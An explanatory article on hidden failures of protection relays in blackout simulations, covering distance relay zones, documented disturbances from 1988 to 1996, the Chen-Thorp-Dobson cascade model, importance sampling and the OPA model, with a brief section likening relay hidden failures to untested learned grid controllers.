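# Hidden failures of protection relays in blackout models as a precedent for opaque controllers

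## What are protection relays and hidden failures?

A protection relay measures current and voltage on part of an electric grid, such as a transmission line, and trips a circuit breaker to disconnect that part when the readings indicate a fault. Some of the many thousands of relays in a large grid have a defect or a bad setting that has no effect in ordinary operation and shows up only after something else has gone wrong. Power engineers call this a hidden failure, and hidden failures have helped turn single faults into regional blackouts. From the late 1990s, researchers who simulated such blackouts used a few probabilities to represent the unknown condition of each relay. How well that worked matters beyond relays, because grid planners now have to deal with automatic controls, some built with machine learning, whose behaviour in rare states nobody can predict from a design document.

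### Faults, breakers and where the power goes

A transmission grid connects power stations to cities by many routes. A fault is a short circuit on the grid, which can happen when lightning strikes a line or when a tree or a coat of ice gives the current a path to the ground. Current rises to many times its usual value, nearby voltage drops, and the line must be disconnected before heat ruins equipment or generators fall out of step with one another. Circuit breakers, which are heavy switches at both ends of the line, disconnect it. Horowitz, Phadke and Niemira (2014) write in *Power System Relaying* that the response must in many cases come within a few milliseconds, which is too fast for a human to take part. They also point out that relays generally limit damage rather than prevent it, because they act after some has already happened.

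When a line is disconnected, the power it carried moves at once to the remaining routes, because generators still produce it and customers still draw it. Operators do not choose how it divides among those routes. For example, 500 megawatts (MW) might pass between two stations over three parallel lines. Two have the same reactance, which is the opposition a line offers to alternating current, and carry 200 MW each. The third has twice the reactance and carries 100 MW. If one of the first two trips, the other carries 333 MW and the third carries 167 MW. Every line has a limit, often set by how hot the wire may get before it sags or weakens. If the third line's limit is 150 MW, it is now overloaded, and once it trips too, the last line has to carry all 500 MW, two and a half times its original load. A sequence like this, in which each outage shifts power onto other equipment and makes further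 outages more likely, is called a cascade.

Operators guard against this by running the grid so that it stays reliable after the loss of any one key generator or line. *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's report on the 2003 Northeast blackout, calls this rule the N-1 criterion. If demand still exceeds generation, the frequency of the alternating current drops, and automatic devices cut off blocks of customers to save the rest of the system. This is called load shedding. In blackout simulators, the term also means the demand that a model fails to serve, which is a measure of blackout size.

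The N-1 rule covers the loss of one component, but a faulty relay can turn one loss into two. *Hidden Failures in Protection Systems* (Elizondo de la Garza, 2000), a Virginia Tech thesis that reviewed the industry's disturbance reports, describes a case in Idaho on 14 December 1994. A fault hit one of two parallel lines, and the relays cleared it properly. A defective relay then opened a breaker on the second line, and because of the substation's layout, a trip signal also went to a third. Nine seconds after the fault, a smaller line tripped on overload, others followed, and the western grid broke into five islands.

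### How a distance relay works

The relay that recurs throughout the blackout literature is the distance relay. It takes the voltage V and the current I at its own end of the line and divides one by the other:

Z = V / I

The result, Z, is the apparent impedance in ohms. Wire has a nearly constant impedance per kilometre, so during a short circuit Z grows with the distance to the fault. On a 345-kilovolt line, the voltage to ground is about 199 kilovolts, so the relay computes 199 ohms when 1,000 amperes are flowing. If the line has an impedance of 0.37 ohms per kilometre, a solid short circuit 100 kilometres away lowers Z to 37 ohms.

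Impedance has an angle as well as a size, because current lags behind voltage by an amount that depends on the circuit it flows through. Engineers therefore plot Z on a plane, with resistance along one axis and reactance along the other. A common type, the mho relay, trips for any Z inside a circle that passes through the origin and has its center in the direction of the line's impedance angle. Short circuits give a Z near that angle, while ordinary load gives a Z off to the side and usually much farther from the origin.

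A distance relay has several such zones, each with its own reach and delay. The reaches of zones 2 and 3 in the table follow Elizondo de la Garza's examples. The delays come from *Case Study* (Mulawarman, Arndt and colleagues, 2025), in which engineers at two American utilities and a relay manufacturer describe current practice. A cycle is one sixtieth of a second.

| Zone | Typical reach | Delay before tripping |
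|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 to 90% of the relay's own line | None |
| 2 | The whole line plus about 20% more | 14 to 30 cycles (0.2 to 0.5 seconds) |
| 3 | The whole line plus about 120% of the longest line beyond it | 45 to 90 cycles (0.75 to 1.5 seconds) |

Zone 1 stops short of the far end of the line so that a small measuring error cannot trip the line for a fault on the next one. Zones 2 and 3 deliberately reach past the end as backup. Suppose line A–B connects to line B–C, and a fault occurs on B–C close to B. The zone 2 and zone 3 elements at A detect the fault and start their timers. The relays on B–C should clear the fault within a few cycles, after which the timers at A reset. If the breaker at B fails to open, the timers run out and the relay at A disconnects line A–B.

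Zone 3 is hard to set. Other generators often feed current into station B, so the relay at A measures only part of the fault current and the fault appears farther away than it is. In an example circuit from Mulawarman and colleagues, where every impedance is 1 ohm, a fault 2 ohms from the relay reads as 4 ohms. The engineer has to double the reach to cover it, but a longer reach also makes the relay more likely to trip when there is no fault, because heavy current and low voltage both lower Z. If the 345-kilovolt line above carries 3,000 amperes at 85% of normal voltage, Z falls to 56 ohms without a short circuit, and a zone 3 with a long enough reach will trip, as several did in August 2003.

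North American rules have since limited the reach. A relay must tolerate a load impedance of

Z_load = 0.85 V / (√3 × 1.5 × I_rating)

where V is the voltage between two conductors and I_rating is the highest seasonal current rating of the line. The formula describes a line at one and a half times its rating with the voltage down by 15%. For 345 kilovolts and 2,000 amperes it gives the same 56 ohms. The rule assumes a load angle of 30 degrees, so a mho relay that reaches farthest at 85 degrees may extend to 56 / cos(85° − 30°), or about 98 ohms. An engineer who needs more must add logic that blocks tripping in the region of the plane where load falls.

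### Dependability against security

Horowitz and colleagues divide relay reliability into dependability, the certainty that relays will operate correctly for all the faults they are meant to clear, and security, the certainty that they will not operate incorrectly for any fault. Increasing one tends to reduce the other, and designers have mostly favoured dependability, so the majority of misoperations are unwanted trips. This makes sense in a network with spare routes, where losing a healthy line does little harm but an uncleared fault can destroy equipment. Horowitz and colleagues add that the argument fails when there are few alternative routes, as in an emergency. A cascade is such an emergency, because the alternative routes disappear one after another while the relays keep settings chosen for normal conditions.

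Utilities still disagree about when to use remote backup zones. Xcel Energy, one of the two utilities in the 2025 case study, puts them on its lines even where a communication link could carry a trip signal to the far station. Great River Energy, the other, generally omits them where such a link exists. It accepts the small risk that a substation battery fails and disables all local protection, reasoning that human error in relay settings causes misoperations far more often.

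### What makes a failure hidden

The concept of hidden failures developed in the 1990s around Arun Phadke at Virginia Tech and James Thorp at Cornell. In *Analysis of power system disturbances due to relay hidden failures*, Tamronglak (1994) reviewed the annual disturbance reports of the North American Electric Reliability Council and concluded that the most troublesome relay failures were ones that could stay hidden until an abnormal state exposed them. Tamronglak defined a hidden failure as a permanent defect that makes a relay wrongly remove equipment "as a direct consequence of another switching event". A Virginia Tech report of the same year, *Anatomy of power system blackouts and preventive strategies by rational supervision*, listed component failures, inappropriate settings and incorrect external connections among the possible defects. In *Expose hidden failures to prevent cascading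 outages*, Phadke and Thorp (1996) named nearby faults, overloads and reversed power flows as triggers of hidden failures, and found that relays were involved in three quarters of major disturbances.

Unlike an ordinary breakdown, a hidden failure causes no discernible change in the state of the network, as Phadke wrote in *Hidden failures in electric power systems*. Chen, Thorp and Dobson (2005) describe it as a defect that lies dormant until operating conditions turn abnormal. Whether a defect stays hidden depends on the relay's logic, which Elizondo de la Garza illustrates with two parts of the same distance relay. Zone 1 opens the breaker when a single contact closes, so if that contact sticks shut, the breaker opens immediately and a crew goes out to find the cause. Zone 3 needs two contacts in series to close, one from the measuring element and one from the timer. If the timer contact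 sticks shut, nothing happens, perhaps for years. When a fault later occurs within the zone's reach, the measuring contact closes and the relay immediately disconnects its own healthy line, just as other relays are correctly removing the faulted one.

A hidden failure caused by corrosion contributed to a large disturbance in the western United States on 2 July 1996. A relay on the Round Up–LaGrande line in Oregon used the line voltage to hold a contact open against the pull of the current. Corrosion under a metal connector slowly weakened the voltage signal until, at some unknown time, the contact closed. Technicians had tested the relay in March, but investigators noted that routine maintenance would not have caught the problem. The line stayed in service because a second contact, which closes only on high current, was still open. On 2 July, two other lines tripped and an automatic scheme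 shut down 1,040 MW of generation. Current on the Oregon line rose, and the second contact closed too. This tripped the line, which lowered voltages further in a disturbance that already involved a voltage problem.

In the same disturbance, a zone 3 relay disconnected the Mill Creek–Antelope line because a mild overload and mildly low voltage had brought Z inside its zone. Elizondo de la Garza counts this as a hidden failure because the engineers who chose the setting had not studied such conditions, but also writes, somewhat inconsistently, that the relay "did not do anything wrong". The difference between a faulty relay and a healthy one matters to a modeller because a timer contact sticks by chance, while a healthy relay with a known setting will trip every time the same state recurs. A simulation with enough detail could predict that trip.

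Bad settings can also affect several devices at once. In August 1992, firefighters spraying two burning palm trees in California caused a short circuit on a 230-kilovolt line. Two breaker-failure relays, which open neighbouring breakers if the intended one fails to open, were set to wait 1.5 cycles instead of 10. Both acted before the line's own protection could clear the short circuit, and the event interrupted 739 MW of load. In a common-mode failure like this one, devices fail together because they share a setting, a design or a program. A calculation that treats their failures as independent will greatly underestimate how often they fail together.

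Modern digital relays remove some of these defects. Barnes, Mate and Tabarez (2021), in *The Risk of Hidden Failures to the United States Electrical Grid*, note that such relays have no mechanical timers to stick and can test themselves. But the self-tests miss errors in the input circuits and output contacts, and they cannot detect incorrect settings. Barnes and colleagues also cite evidence that maintenance becomes the main source of hidden failures, because a technician may forget to restore the original settings.

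Researchers disagree about whether a relay that fails to act counts as a hidden failure. Tamronglak and Elizondo de la Garza exclude such relays for ordinary line protection because backup protection will eventually clear the fault. Barnes and colleagues include them because the backup disconnects more of the grid than necessary. Elizondo de la Garza makes an exception for schemes that protect the whole system, since these may have no backup. In April 1988, a faulty contact in Hydro-Québec's control centre blocked a load-shedding signal, and the entire system blacked out, losing 18,500 MW.

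### The region of vulnerability

A hidden failure takes effect only when a suitable event occurs within a certain area, which Tamronglak called the region of vulnerability. For example, a directional overcurrent relay at station A should trip line A–B for faults towards B. It has two contacts in series, one that closes when current is high and one that closes when current flows towards B. If the directional contact sticks shut and a fault then strikes a different line leaving A, behind the relay, a large current flows in the wrong direction, from B through A–B to the fault. The directional contact of a healthy relay would stay open and keep A–B in service, but the faulty relay trips, so the grid loses A–B as well as the faulted line. The region of vulnerability consists of every location behind the relay where a fault would drive enough reverse current through A–B to exceed the relay's current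 setting. A lower setting enlarges the region. A fault far enough away has no effect, because the impedance in between limits the current.

Meyur (2022), in *Cascading Failures in Power Grids*, describes the general case with sets. Let R be the set of conditions under which a healthy relay trips, and H the set under which the defective one trips. H contains all of R, and the defective relay trips needlessly under conditions that are in H but not in R. Here, R is high current in the forward direction and H is high current in either direction, so the needless trips occur when high current flows in reverse.

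The same reasoning gives the region for a distance relay with a stuck timer. In Elizondo de la Garza's example, a stuck zone 2 timer exposes line A–B to faults on the near part of B–C, out to 20% of the impedance of A–B. With a stuck zone 3 timer, the region extends to 120% of the impedance of B–C, so the zone with the longest reach also has the largest region. Frequency relays have no useful boundary because frequency is nearly the same across a whole interconnected grid.

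Researchers call it exposure when a nearby outage creates the conditions in which a hidden failure can act. Barnes and colleagues say the exposed region is typically limited to adjacent lines and substations, so a simulator need not check every relay after every outage. The corroded relay of 1996 fits this simplification poorly, because the outages that set it off were on lines running west from a power station in Wyoming, hundreds of kilometres from the relay in Oregon.

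### DC load flow

To follow a cascade, a simulator has to recompute the flow on every line after each outage, and to repeat the exercise for thousands of imagined blackouts. Neglecting resistance, the power on a line between stations 1 and 2 is

P = (V₁V₂ / X) sin(θ₁ − θ₂)

where X is the reactance and θ₁ and θ₂ say how far the voltage wave at each station runs ahead of or behind a common reference. DC load flow simplifies this. It fixes every voltage at its nominal value, which counts as 1, and replaces the sine of the angle difference with the difference itself:

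P = (θ₁ − θ₂) / X

The DC load flow is named for its likeness to Ohm's law for direct current, though the grid it models still runs on alternating current. The power entering each station must equal the power leaving it, so the model represents the whole grid as a set of linear equations that a computer can solve very quickly. The three-line example above is a DC load flow done by hand. All three lines have the same angle difference, so each carries power in inverse proportion to its reactance.

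Meyur points out that this fast, linear method ignores reactive power and so cannot represent voltage collapse or generators falling out of step. Reactive power surges back and forth without doing net work, but it holds voltage up. A full calculation can fail to converge, which the 1994 Virginia Tech report used as a warning sign, but the linear equations give an answer even for a state the real grid could not sustain. A distance relay measures Z as V/I. Because the model holds V constant, sagging voltage cannot bring Z into zone 3, so a simulator using this method has to add relay trips by a separate rule or probability.

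According to Barnes and colleagues, even commercial programs with more detailed physics, which simulate a grid's motion through time, often neglect protection because each trip introduces a jump in the equations and the solver may find no solution after it. They also cite a comparison by Fitzmaurice and colleagues, in which simpler models that step from one steady state to the next produced sequences of line failures close to those of dynamic models. This partly supports the simpler approach, though agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement with a real blackout.

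### Opaque and learned controllers

An opaque controller is an automatic control whose behaviour in rare states cannot be predicted from its design or documentation. A learned controller acts by a rule that came from training on data or simulations rather than from an engineer. Relay research already has examples. *An Effective Zone-3 Supervision of Distance Relay* (Sahoo, Samantaray and Bhalja, 2021) proposed a deep-learning scheme to prevent wrong zone 3 trips and tested it on a standard 39-bus model of the New England grid. Training shapes what such a controller does in states like those in the training set. It still produces an output in other states, but good performance on ordinary days is little evidence that the output will be sensible. As with a stuck timer, the fault may stay hidden until the grid reaches an unusual state, when a wrong action does the most harm. An engineer can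 go through a relay's logic diagram contact by contact and work out where each defect would act, but a trained network has no such diagram, so a modeller has to search for the states in which it acts wrongly.

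## How does a hidden-failure simulation work?

A hidden-failure simulation trips a random line in a model grid, calculates where the power goes, and lets lines next to the outage trip wrongly with a small probability. It continues until no more lines trip, records how much load the grid has lost, and starts again with another random line. Thousands of runs give an estimate of how often the model grid suffers blackouts of each size.

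The simulation picks failures at random because nobody knows which relays in a real grid are defective, and no computer could try every combination of failures. Baldick, Chowdhury, Dobson and colleagues (2008), in *Initial review of methods for cascading failure analysis*, point out that a grid with n components has n^k possible sequences of k failures. With 5,000 components and four failures, that is more than 600 trillion sequences, and a large blackout can involve tens or hundreds of events.

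*Cascading dynamics and mitigation assessment in power system disturbances* (Chen, Thorp and Dobson, 2005) represents the unknown condition of every relay by a single number, p, the probability that an exposed line trips wrongly. The model built on several years of work at Cornell on more detailed simulations.

### Earlier models

Chen and colleagues took their exposure rule from a 1998 paper by Thorp, Phadke, Horowitz and Tamronglak. A line that trips exposes every line that shares a bus with it. A bus is a network node where lines, generators or customers connect, roughly corresponding to a substation.

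*An Importance Sampling Application* (Bae and Thorp, 1998) gives an example in which one correct trip exposes four lines. Each line either holds or trips wrongly, which gives 16 possible outcomes. If each line has a 1% chance of tripping wrongly, all four hold 96.1% of the time, exactly one trips 3.9% of the time, and two or more trip about once in 1,700 cases. A line that trips wrongly exposes its own neighbours, so wrong trips can spread across the grid.

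In this early model, the probability depended on the apparent impedance Z that a distance relay measures. It stayed constant while Z was below three times the zone 3 setting and fell above that, so a lightly loaded line, which has a high Z, was unlikely to trip. Bae and Thorp also let generators trip wrongly at the limit of the reactive power they could supply or absorb, because generators had tripped needlessly at low voltage in the western blackouts of 1996. Their later paper, *A stochastic study of hidden failures in power system protection* (1999), solved the full alternating-current equations by iteration and switched to DC load flow only when that failed to converge.

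The aim of this work was to find weak spots in the protection system. In one example from the 1998 paper, with p at 0.09, the loss of a single line led to 163 sequences of outages. Only seven of them contributed noticeably to the total blackout probability of 0.0104, and the most likely, with a probability of 0.0081, consisted of two wrong trips. In *Detecting and Improving the Vulnerable Links in the Power Network*, Bae and Thorp then halved the failure probability of one line at a time on a 39-bus model of the New England grid. The three lines where this helped most were also the most likely to be involved in simulated blackouts.

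*Computer Simulation of Cascading Disturbances in Electric Power Systems* (Thorp and Wang, 2001) scaled the method up to a model of the New York grid with 2,935 buses and 6,571 lines. Using a cluster of 256 processors, Thorp and Wang simulated 41,053 blackouts of more than 10 MW. They scored each relay by summing probability times lost load over every simulated blackout that involved it. Two relays near the Indian Point power plant scored far above the rest, and the third-ranked relay had only 12% of the top score. Thorp and Wang also calculated which ten relays a utility with a limited budget should replace first. This list left out the third-ranked relay and included the twentieth, presumably because replacing one relay in a chain leaves less to gain from replacing another in the same chain.

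However, Thorp and Wang gave every relay the same failure curve and every line the same chance of starting a disturbance. Their ranking therefore shows where a hidden failure would do the most damage, but not which relays are likely to have one. They acknowledged that they did not model New York's actual relays, and they expected that most of the top-ranked relays already had a lower probability of failure.

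### The Chen-Thorp-Dobson loop

To study how blackout sizes are distributed and what changes the distribution, Chen and colleagues used simpler physics than their predecessors. Chen, Thorp and Parashar (2001), in *Analysis of Electric Power System Disturbance Data*, had already given each line an imaginary fuse whose chance of blowing wrongly depended on the power flowing through the line. The 2005 model keeps this idea, uses DC load flow throughout, and has no generator trips. Its probability depends on flow rather than impedance because DC load flow holds every voltage constant and so cannot produce a realistic impedance.

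Starting from a normal state of the grid, the program goes through these steps:

1. Choose a line at random and trip it.
2. Solve the DC load flow for the remaining grid.
3. If a line is over its limit, trip it.
4. If no line is over its limit, find all the lines that share a bus with the last line to trip, and use the probability curve to decide whether one of them trips wrongly.
5. Check whether the grid has split into islands, and if so, simulate each island separately.
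6. If necessary, change the output of generators and shed load until every flow is within its limit.
7. If another line is due to trip, return to step 2. Otherwise, record the lost load, the order of the outages and the probability of the whole sequence.

For step 2, the program solves the linear equations P = Bθ, where P lists the net power entering the grid at each bus, θ lists the voltage angles, and the matrix B contains the reactances and layout of the lines. Each line outage changes B, so the program has to solve the equations again.

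The program trips only one line at a time. If several exposed lines might trip, it picks the one most likely to trip. Chen and colleagues justify this by citing the industry's disturbance reports, in which hidden failures spread along a single path and simultaneous trips are rare. The simplification excludes events such as the Idaho disturbance of 1994, in which one defective relay led to trip signals on two healthy lines.

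Step 6, called redispatch, stands in for everything that operators and automatic controls do to relieve overloads. The program uses linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution when the goal and all the constraints are linear. If D_k is the demand at bus k and C_k the part of it that goes unserved, the program minimises the sum of all C_k under four conditions:

- Total generation equals the demand that remains after load shedding.
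- Each generator stays between its minimum and maximum output.
- The flow on each line stays within its limit in either direction.
- No bus sheds more load than it has, so C_k lies between 0 and D_k.

Redispatch can reduce the load lost in the earlier example of three parallel lines. After one of the two stronger lines trips, the other carries 333 MW and the third carries 167 MW, which is above its limit of 150 MW. If the customers have no other supply, the program must shed at least 50 MW, so that the stronger line carries 300 MW and the third carries 150 MW. Without redispatch, the third line trips and leaves 500 MW on the last one. If that line's limit is 350 MW, it trips too, and all 500 MW of load is lost.

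The redispatch calculation assumes complete knowledge of the grid and generators that respond at once, so real operators rarely do as well. Chen and colleagues compensate by delaying redispatch. In their base case, it happens only after every third trip or when the grid splits into islands, and overloads can spread until then.

### The probability curve

All lines share one probability curve. Below a line's limit, the probability of a wrong trip is low, and above the limit it rises linearly until it reaches 1 at 1.4 times the limit. If the low part is a constant p, F is the flow and F_max is the limit, then the rising part is

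probability = p + (1 − p) × (F / F_max − 1) / 0.4

With p at 0.01, an exposed line carrying 120% of its limit would trip with a probability of about 0.5.

The published steps never use this rising part of the curve, because the program trips lines that are over their limits first and uses the curve only when there are none. Every exposed line is then within its limit and has the same probability, p. The rule for choosing between several exposed lines picks the one with the highest probability, so it cannot choose when they are all equal. Thorp and Wang's model also dealt with overloads first, but this caused no such problem because its curve depended on impedance, which can differ between lines that are all within their limits.

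The rising part of the curve would have an effect if the limit in step 3 were higher than the one in the curve, such as an emergency rating that a line can bear for a short time. Chen and colleagues do not mention two limits, so it is unclear from the paper how the curve worked in practice. As written, the steps give lines two ways to trip. An overloaded line always trips, wherever it is, and a line within its limit trips with probability p when a neighbour goes out.

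### Why only the first exposure counts

During a cascade, several of a line's neighbours can trip one after another. Earlier versions of the model gave the line the same probability p of tripping wrongly each time, so with p at 0.01, a line exposed four times had a 3.9% chance of tripping wrongly at some point. Chen and colleagues set the probability to zero after the first exposure, which keeps the total at 1%.

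Chen and colleagues argue that a relay that is going to act wrongly will most likely do so at the first opportunity. This fits the definition of a hidden failure as a permanent defect, since a relay that has come through one exposure has in effect been tested for the defect. Modelling relays this way also makes the cascade move outward, because lines that have already held cannot trip wrongly later, and new wrong trips occur among the most recently exposed lines. Chen and colleagues say this pattern agrees with recorded disturbances.

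Meyur describes representing permanent defects more directly, by drawing a random set of defective relays before the cascade begins. If every exposure is enough to trigger a defect, this is equivalent to allowing a wrong trip only on first exposure. But some defects need particular conditions. The corroded relay in Oregon in 1996 acted only when the current on its line was high enough to close a second contact. Such a relay could fail to trip when a lightly loaded neighbouring line goes out, then trip later in the same cascade when flows are heavier. The 2005 model does not allow this.

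### Importance sampling

Most simulated cascades end almost immediately because exposed lines rarely trip. Bae and Thorp calculated that estimating a probability ρ to within 20% with 95% confidence takes about 100/ρ runs. For a one-in-a-million blackout, that is about 100 million runs.

The Virginia Tech report *Anatomy of power system blackouts and preventive strategies* had already used a remedy called importance sampling, and Chen and colleagues adopted it too. The program makes wrong trips artificially likely, so that blackouts happen often, and then corrects for this by giving each simulated sequence a weight:

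weight = actual probability of the sequence / probability used in the simulation

Suppose a blackout requires two wrong trips, each with an actual probability of 0.01. The blackout then has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so it would appear about once in 10,000 ordinary runs. If the program raises the probability of each trip to 0.2, the blackout appears in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of runs, or about 400 times in 10,000. To correct for this, the program gives each appearance a weight of 0.0001 / 0.04 = 0.0025. Multiplying the observed frequency by the weight gives the correct probability, 0.04 × 0.0025 = 0.0001, based on about 400 examples instead of one.

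The full calculation also includes the exposed lines that held. For example, three other lines might be exposed and hold, each with an actual probability of 0.99 but a simulated probability of 0.8. The blackout then appears in about 2% of runs with a weight of 0.0047, so its estimated probability is 0.000097.

Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 assumes that the two relays fail independently. In a common-mode failure, such as one wrong setting shared by both, the true probability that both fail could be close to 0.01, a hundred times higher. Importance sampling cannot correct this error, because it reproduces the probabilities the modeller supplied.

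The method can also do worse than ordinary simulation. Guo, Liu and colleagues proved in *Towards High-Efficiency Cascading Outage Simulation and Analysis in Power Systems* (2016) that it does better with the same number of runs only if the weights of the blackouts of interest, averaged according to each blackout's actual probability, come to less than 1. The altered probabilities must therefore make those blackouts more common. For example, a large blackout might begin with one wrong trip and spread by overload while 15 other exposed lines hold. With the same altered probability of 0.2, its weight is (0.01 / 0.2) × (0.99 / 0.8)^15, or about 1.2, so it occurs less often than in ordinary simulation. Guo and colleagues write that earlier cascade studies had used importance sampling heuristically, without knowing when it works or how to set its parameters.

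Ordinary simulation can also be unreliable. Guo and colleagues ran ten batches of 2,000 ordinary simulations on a 300-bus network, and the batches gave widely differing estimates and contained few blackouts above 800 MW. Chen and colleagues don't report the altered probabilities they used or the number of runs behind each curve, and their plots of blackout size have no error bars. It is therefore hard to judge the far end of each curve, where the largest and rarest blackouts are.

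Some of the earlier work did not use weights. The program can calculate the actual probability of any sequence it finds, so Bae and Thorp also tried listing each distinct sequence once and adding up the probabilities. The total is a lower bound because it omits sequences the program never found. Thorp and Wang developed this into a random search that spends as little time as possible on sequences it has already found. They observed that as a sequence gets longer, the lost load grows, but the probability usually shrinks faster. The program therefore abandons a sequence once its expected loss (probability times lost load) falls below half the average for the significant blackouts found so far.

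### The experiments

Chen and colleagues ran their model on the IEEE 118-bus system, a standard test network, and on a simplified version of the western North American grid with 179 buses, 203 transmission lines and 29 generators, based on conditions on 12 December 1994. They varied one setting at a time and kept the others at their base values.

| Setting | Base value | Values compared |
|---|---|---|
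| Loading (average ratio of line flow to line limit) | The critical loading | 0.65, 0.79 and 0.93 on the 118-bus network |
| Hidden-failure probability p | 0.01 | 0.005 and 0.02 |
| Spinning reserve (spare capacity of running generators) | 5% | 1%, 10% and 20% |
| Redispatch | After every third trip | After every trip and after every fourth trip |

In each experiment, Chen and colleagues examined the distribution of blackout sizes, particularly its tail, which describes the largest blackouts. In an exponential tail, each additional 1,000 MW makes a blackout rarer by the same factor, so very large blackouts are practically impossible. In a heavy tail, they are far more likely. The team looked for a type of heavy tail called a power law, in which each doubling of size makes a blackout rarer by the same factor. A power law appears as a straight line when both axes of the plot are logarithmic.

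### Critical loading

At very low loading, an outage hardly affects other lines. Several lines can still fail in the same event, but they do so almost independently, so their small probabilities multiply and the distribution of the number of failed lines has an exponential tail. At very high loading, every line is close to its limit, and any outage brings down much of the grid. Chen and colleagues wanted to know what happens at loadings between these extremes.

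On the 118-bus network, the expected loss rose slowly with loading up to about 0.79 and then much more steeply. The paper calls this point the critical loading. The distribution of blackout sizes at 0.79 showed some indication of a power law, but only over a short range, because a small network limits blackout size. At 0.65 and 0.93, the tail looked closer to exponential.

Results from the 179-bus network were slightly different. Its critical loading was about 0.75, according to *First year progress report* (Carreras, Dobson and Thorp, 2001), which reprints earlier papers on the model. There was some evidence of a power law at that loading, but also at 0.85, well above it. The results at 0.85 included an unexpected number of medium-sized blackouts because the program never tripped the 60 transformers or the 45 artificial lines that stood for simplified parts of the grid, so cascades stopped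 there. *Complex Systems Analysis of Series of Blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2004) reports only "some indications of a critical point" from this model.

A critical loading can also arise without relays. Carreras and colleagues include a much more abstract model called CASCADE, in which identical lines start with random loads and each failed line adds the same small load to all the others. The loading is critical when each failure pushes, on average, one more line over its limit. In their example with 100 lines, this happens at an average load of 0.75. At 0.83, all 100 lines fail in 60% of cases.

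The agreement with the 179-bus network extends to the load that each failure adds. In this example, that load is 1/(2n) for n lines, which is close to the average effect of an outage in the network. The agreement may be partly luck, since a real outage shifts most of its power onto a few lines rather than spreading it evenly. Still, Chen and colleagues conclude that the critical loading and the heavy tail probably arise because failures in all these models are random and become more likely as lines carry more load. If so, a heavy tail in a simulation is not evidence that the simulation models relays correctly.

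Chen and colleagues suggest that operators could use simulations to find out how far a grid is from its critical loading and limit the flows accordingly, instead of learning from large blackouts that the margin is too small.

### Reserves, better relays and faster redispatch

Spinning reserve lets generators close to customers take over when lines from elsewhere fail. Carreras and colleagues found that raising it from 1% to 10% on the 179-bus network barely changed the slope of the tail on the logarithmic plot (−1.91 and −1.93). At 20%, however, the tail became closer to exponential.

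Chen and colleagues infer from this that ample reserves would greatly reduce the risk of large blackouts, with two qualifications. They spread the reserve evenly over all generators, but reserve outside a congested area cannot help much when a line into that area fails. Reserves also can only postpone the critical point. If demand keeps growing while line limits stay the same, the lines eventually cannot carry the reserve to customers, and the heavy tail returns.

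Improving the relays had a weaker effect. When p fell from 0.02 to 0.005 on the 179-bus network, the tail became steeper but stayed heavy. Carreras and colleagues report slopes of −1.85 and −2.24, so a blackout ten times larger is about 70 times less frequent with the worse relays and about 170 times less frequent with the better ones. Chen and colleagues point out that this comparison sets an upper bound on the benefit, because it improves every relay in the grid fourfold. A utility that can afford to replace only some of them will get a result between the two curves.

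The likely reason is that wrong trips are only one of the two ways an outage can spread in this model. Better relays make a cascade less likely to start or take a new path, but overloaded lines trip regardless of p. The result also depends on the loading. Chen and colleagues held it at its critical value throughout this experiment, so they did not test whether better relays would help more on a lightly loaded grid, where fewer overloads would spread a cascade.

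Relays can change the outcome of a particular blackout even though their effect on the overall distribution is small. *Towards Probabilistic Dynamic Security Assessment and Enhancement of Large Power Systems* (2025) describes simulations that follow the grid's motion through time and draw uncertain properties of the protection system at random. Each scenario in which this uncertainty was expected to matter was run five times with different draws. The consequences differed between draws in 408 of 834 scenarios. In the others, the draws changed the course of the cascade but not its final outcome.

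Faster redispatch gave the clearest numerical benefit. When the program redispatched after every trip instead of every fourth, large blackouts of every size became less likely and the expected loss fell by almost 60%. As with the relays, this is the best case, because no real control room can relieve every overload before the next line trips.

### Missing data and missing physics

Chen and colleagues say that their results reflect the behaviour of real grids qualitatively but not necessarily quantitatively, because they lacked data on loads, the likelihood of initial faults and the actual probability of hidden failures. They chose a p of roughly 0.01 partly by adjusting it until the simulated tail resembled the one in the blackout record, so some of the agreement with that record results from the adjustment.

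They also acknowledge that DC load flow leaves out voltage problems and frequency oscillations, which can contribute greatly to a cascade. Their predecessors had represented at least some of these effects through generator trips.

The exposure rule is another simplification. Dobson and colleagues stress that failures in real blackouts can spread to distant equipment as well as adjacent components, through changes in flow, voltage and frequency. The 2005 model lets overloads occur anywhere, but a line can trip wrongly only if it shares a bus with the last line to go out. Chen and colleagues call their mechanism "merely a conceptual representation" of relaying, which in reality involves several types of relay whose settings engineers have to coordinate.

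## Does the OPA model represent relays at all?

The basic OPA model contains no relays. When a line reaches its flow limit, the program takes it out of service with a fixed probability, p1. This single number covers every physical cause, such as a relay tripping, the hot wire sagging into a tree, or operators reducing the flow too slowly. People often mistakenly describe OPA as a model of hidden failures, although some later versions do let relays trip wrongly.

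OPA stands for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the Power Systems Engineering Research Center at the University of Wisconsin, and the University of Alaska, whose researchers developed the model around 2001 to explain why real grids seem to operate near a critical loading. The model arrives at a loading by itself, whereas Chen, Thorp and Dobson set the loading of their grid by hand. It does this with two nested loops. The fast loop simulates one day and any cascade that day, and the slow loop changes the grid from one day to the next.

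### The fast loop

Each simulated day represents the daily peak in demand, when blackouts are most likely. The program goes through these steps:

1. Take each line out of service with probability p0, independently of the others.
2. Redispatch: choose the output of each generator, and shed load if necessary, so that every flow stays within its limit.
3. Find the lines that are overloaded in this solution.
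4. Take each overloaded line out of service with probability p1, independently of the others.
5. If any line went out in step 4, return to step 2. Otherwise, record the lost load and the lines involved.

The random outages in step 1 represent accidents and bad weather, according to a 2004 paper on the model that Dobson and Carreras (2005) reprint in *Risk analysis of critical loading and blackouts with cascading events*. Step 2 uses DC load flow and linear programming, as the Chen-Thorp-Dobson model does. An early version weighted shedding a megawatt 100 times as heavily as generating one, so it shed load only as a last resort.

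The early version of OPA, which Carreras and colleagues include in their 2001 progress report, counted a line as "overloaded" if its flow was within 1% of its limit. It used this definition because linear programming keeps every flow within its limit, so no line in the solution exceeds it. A line that close to its limit has probably been under stress.

In the example of three parallel lines, redispatch sheds 50 MW after one of the two stronger lines goes out, which leaves the third line exactly at its limit. If p1 is 0.1, there is a 90% chance that the third line holds and the day ends with a loss of 50 MW. If the third line goes out, redispatch cuts the flow on the last line to its limit of 350 MW, for a total loss of 150 MW. The last line then also has a 10% chance of going out, so customers lose all 500 MW in 1% of cases. In the Chen-Thorp-Dobson model, which trips every overloaded line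 and redispatches later, they would lose all 500 MW every time.

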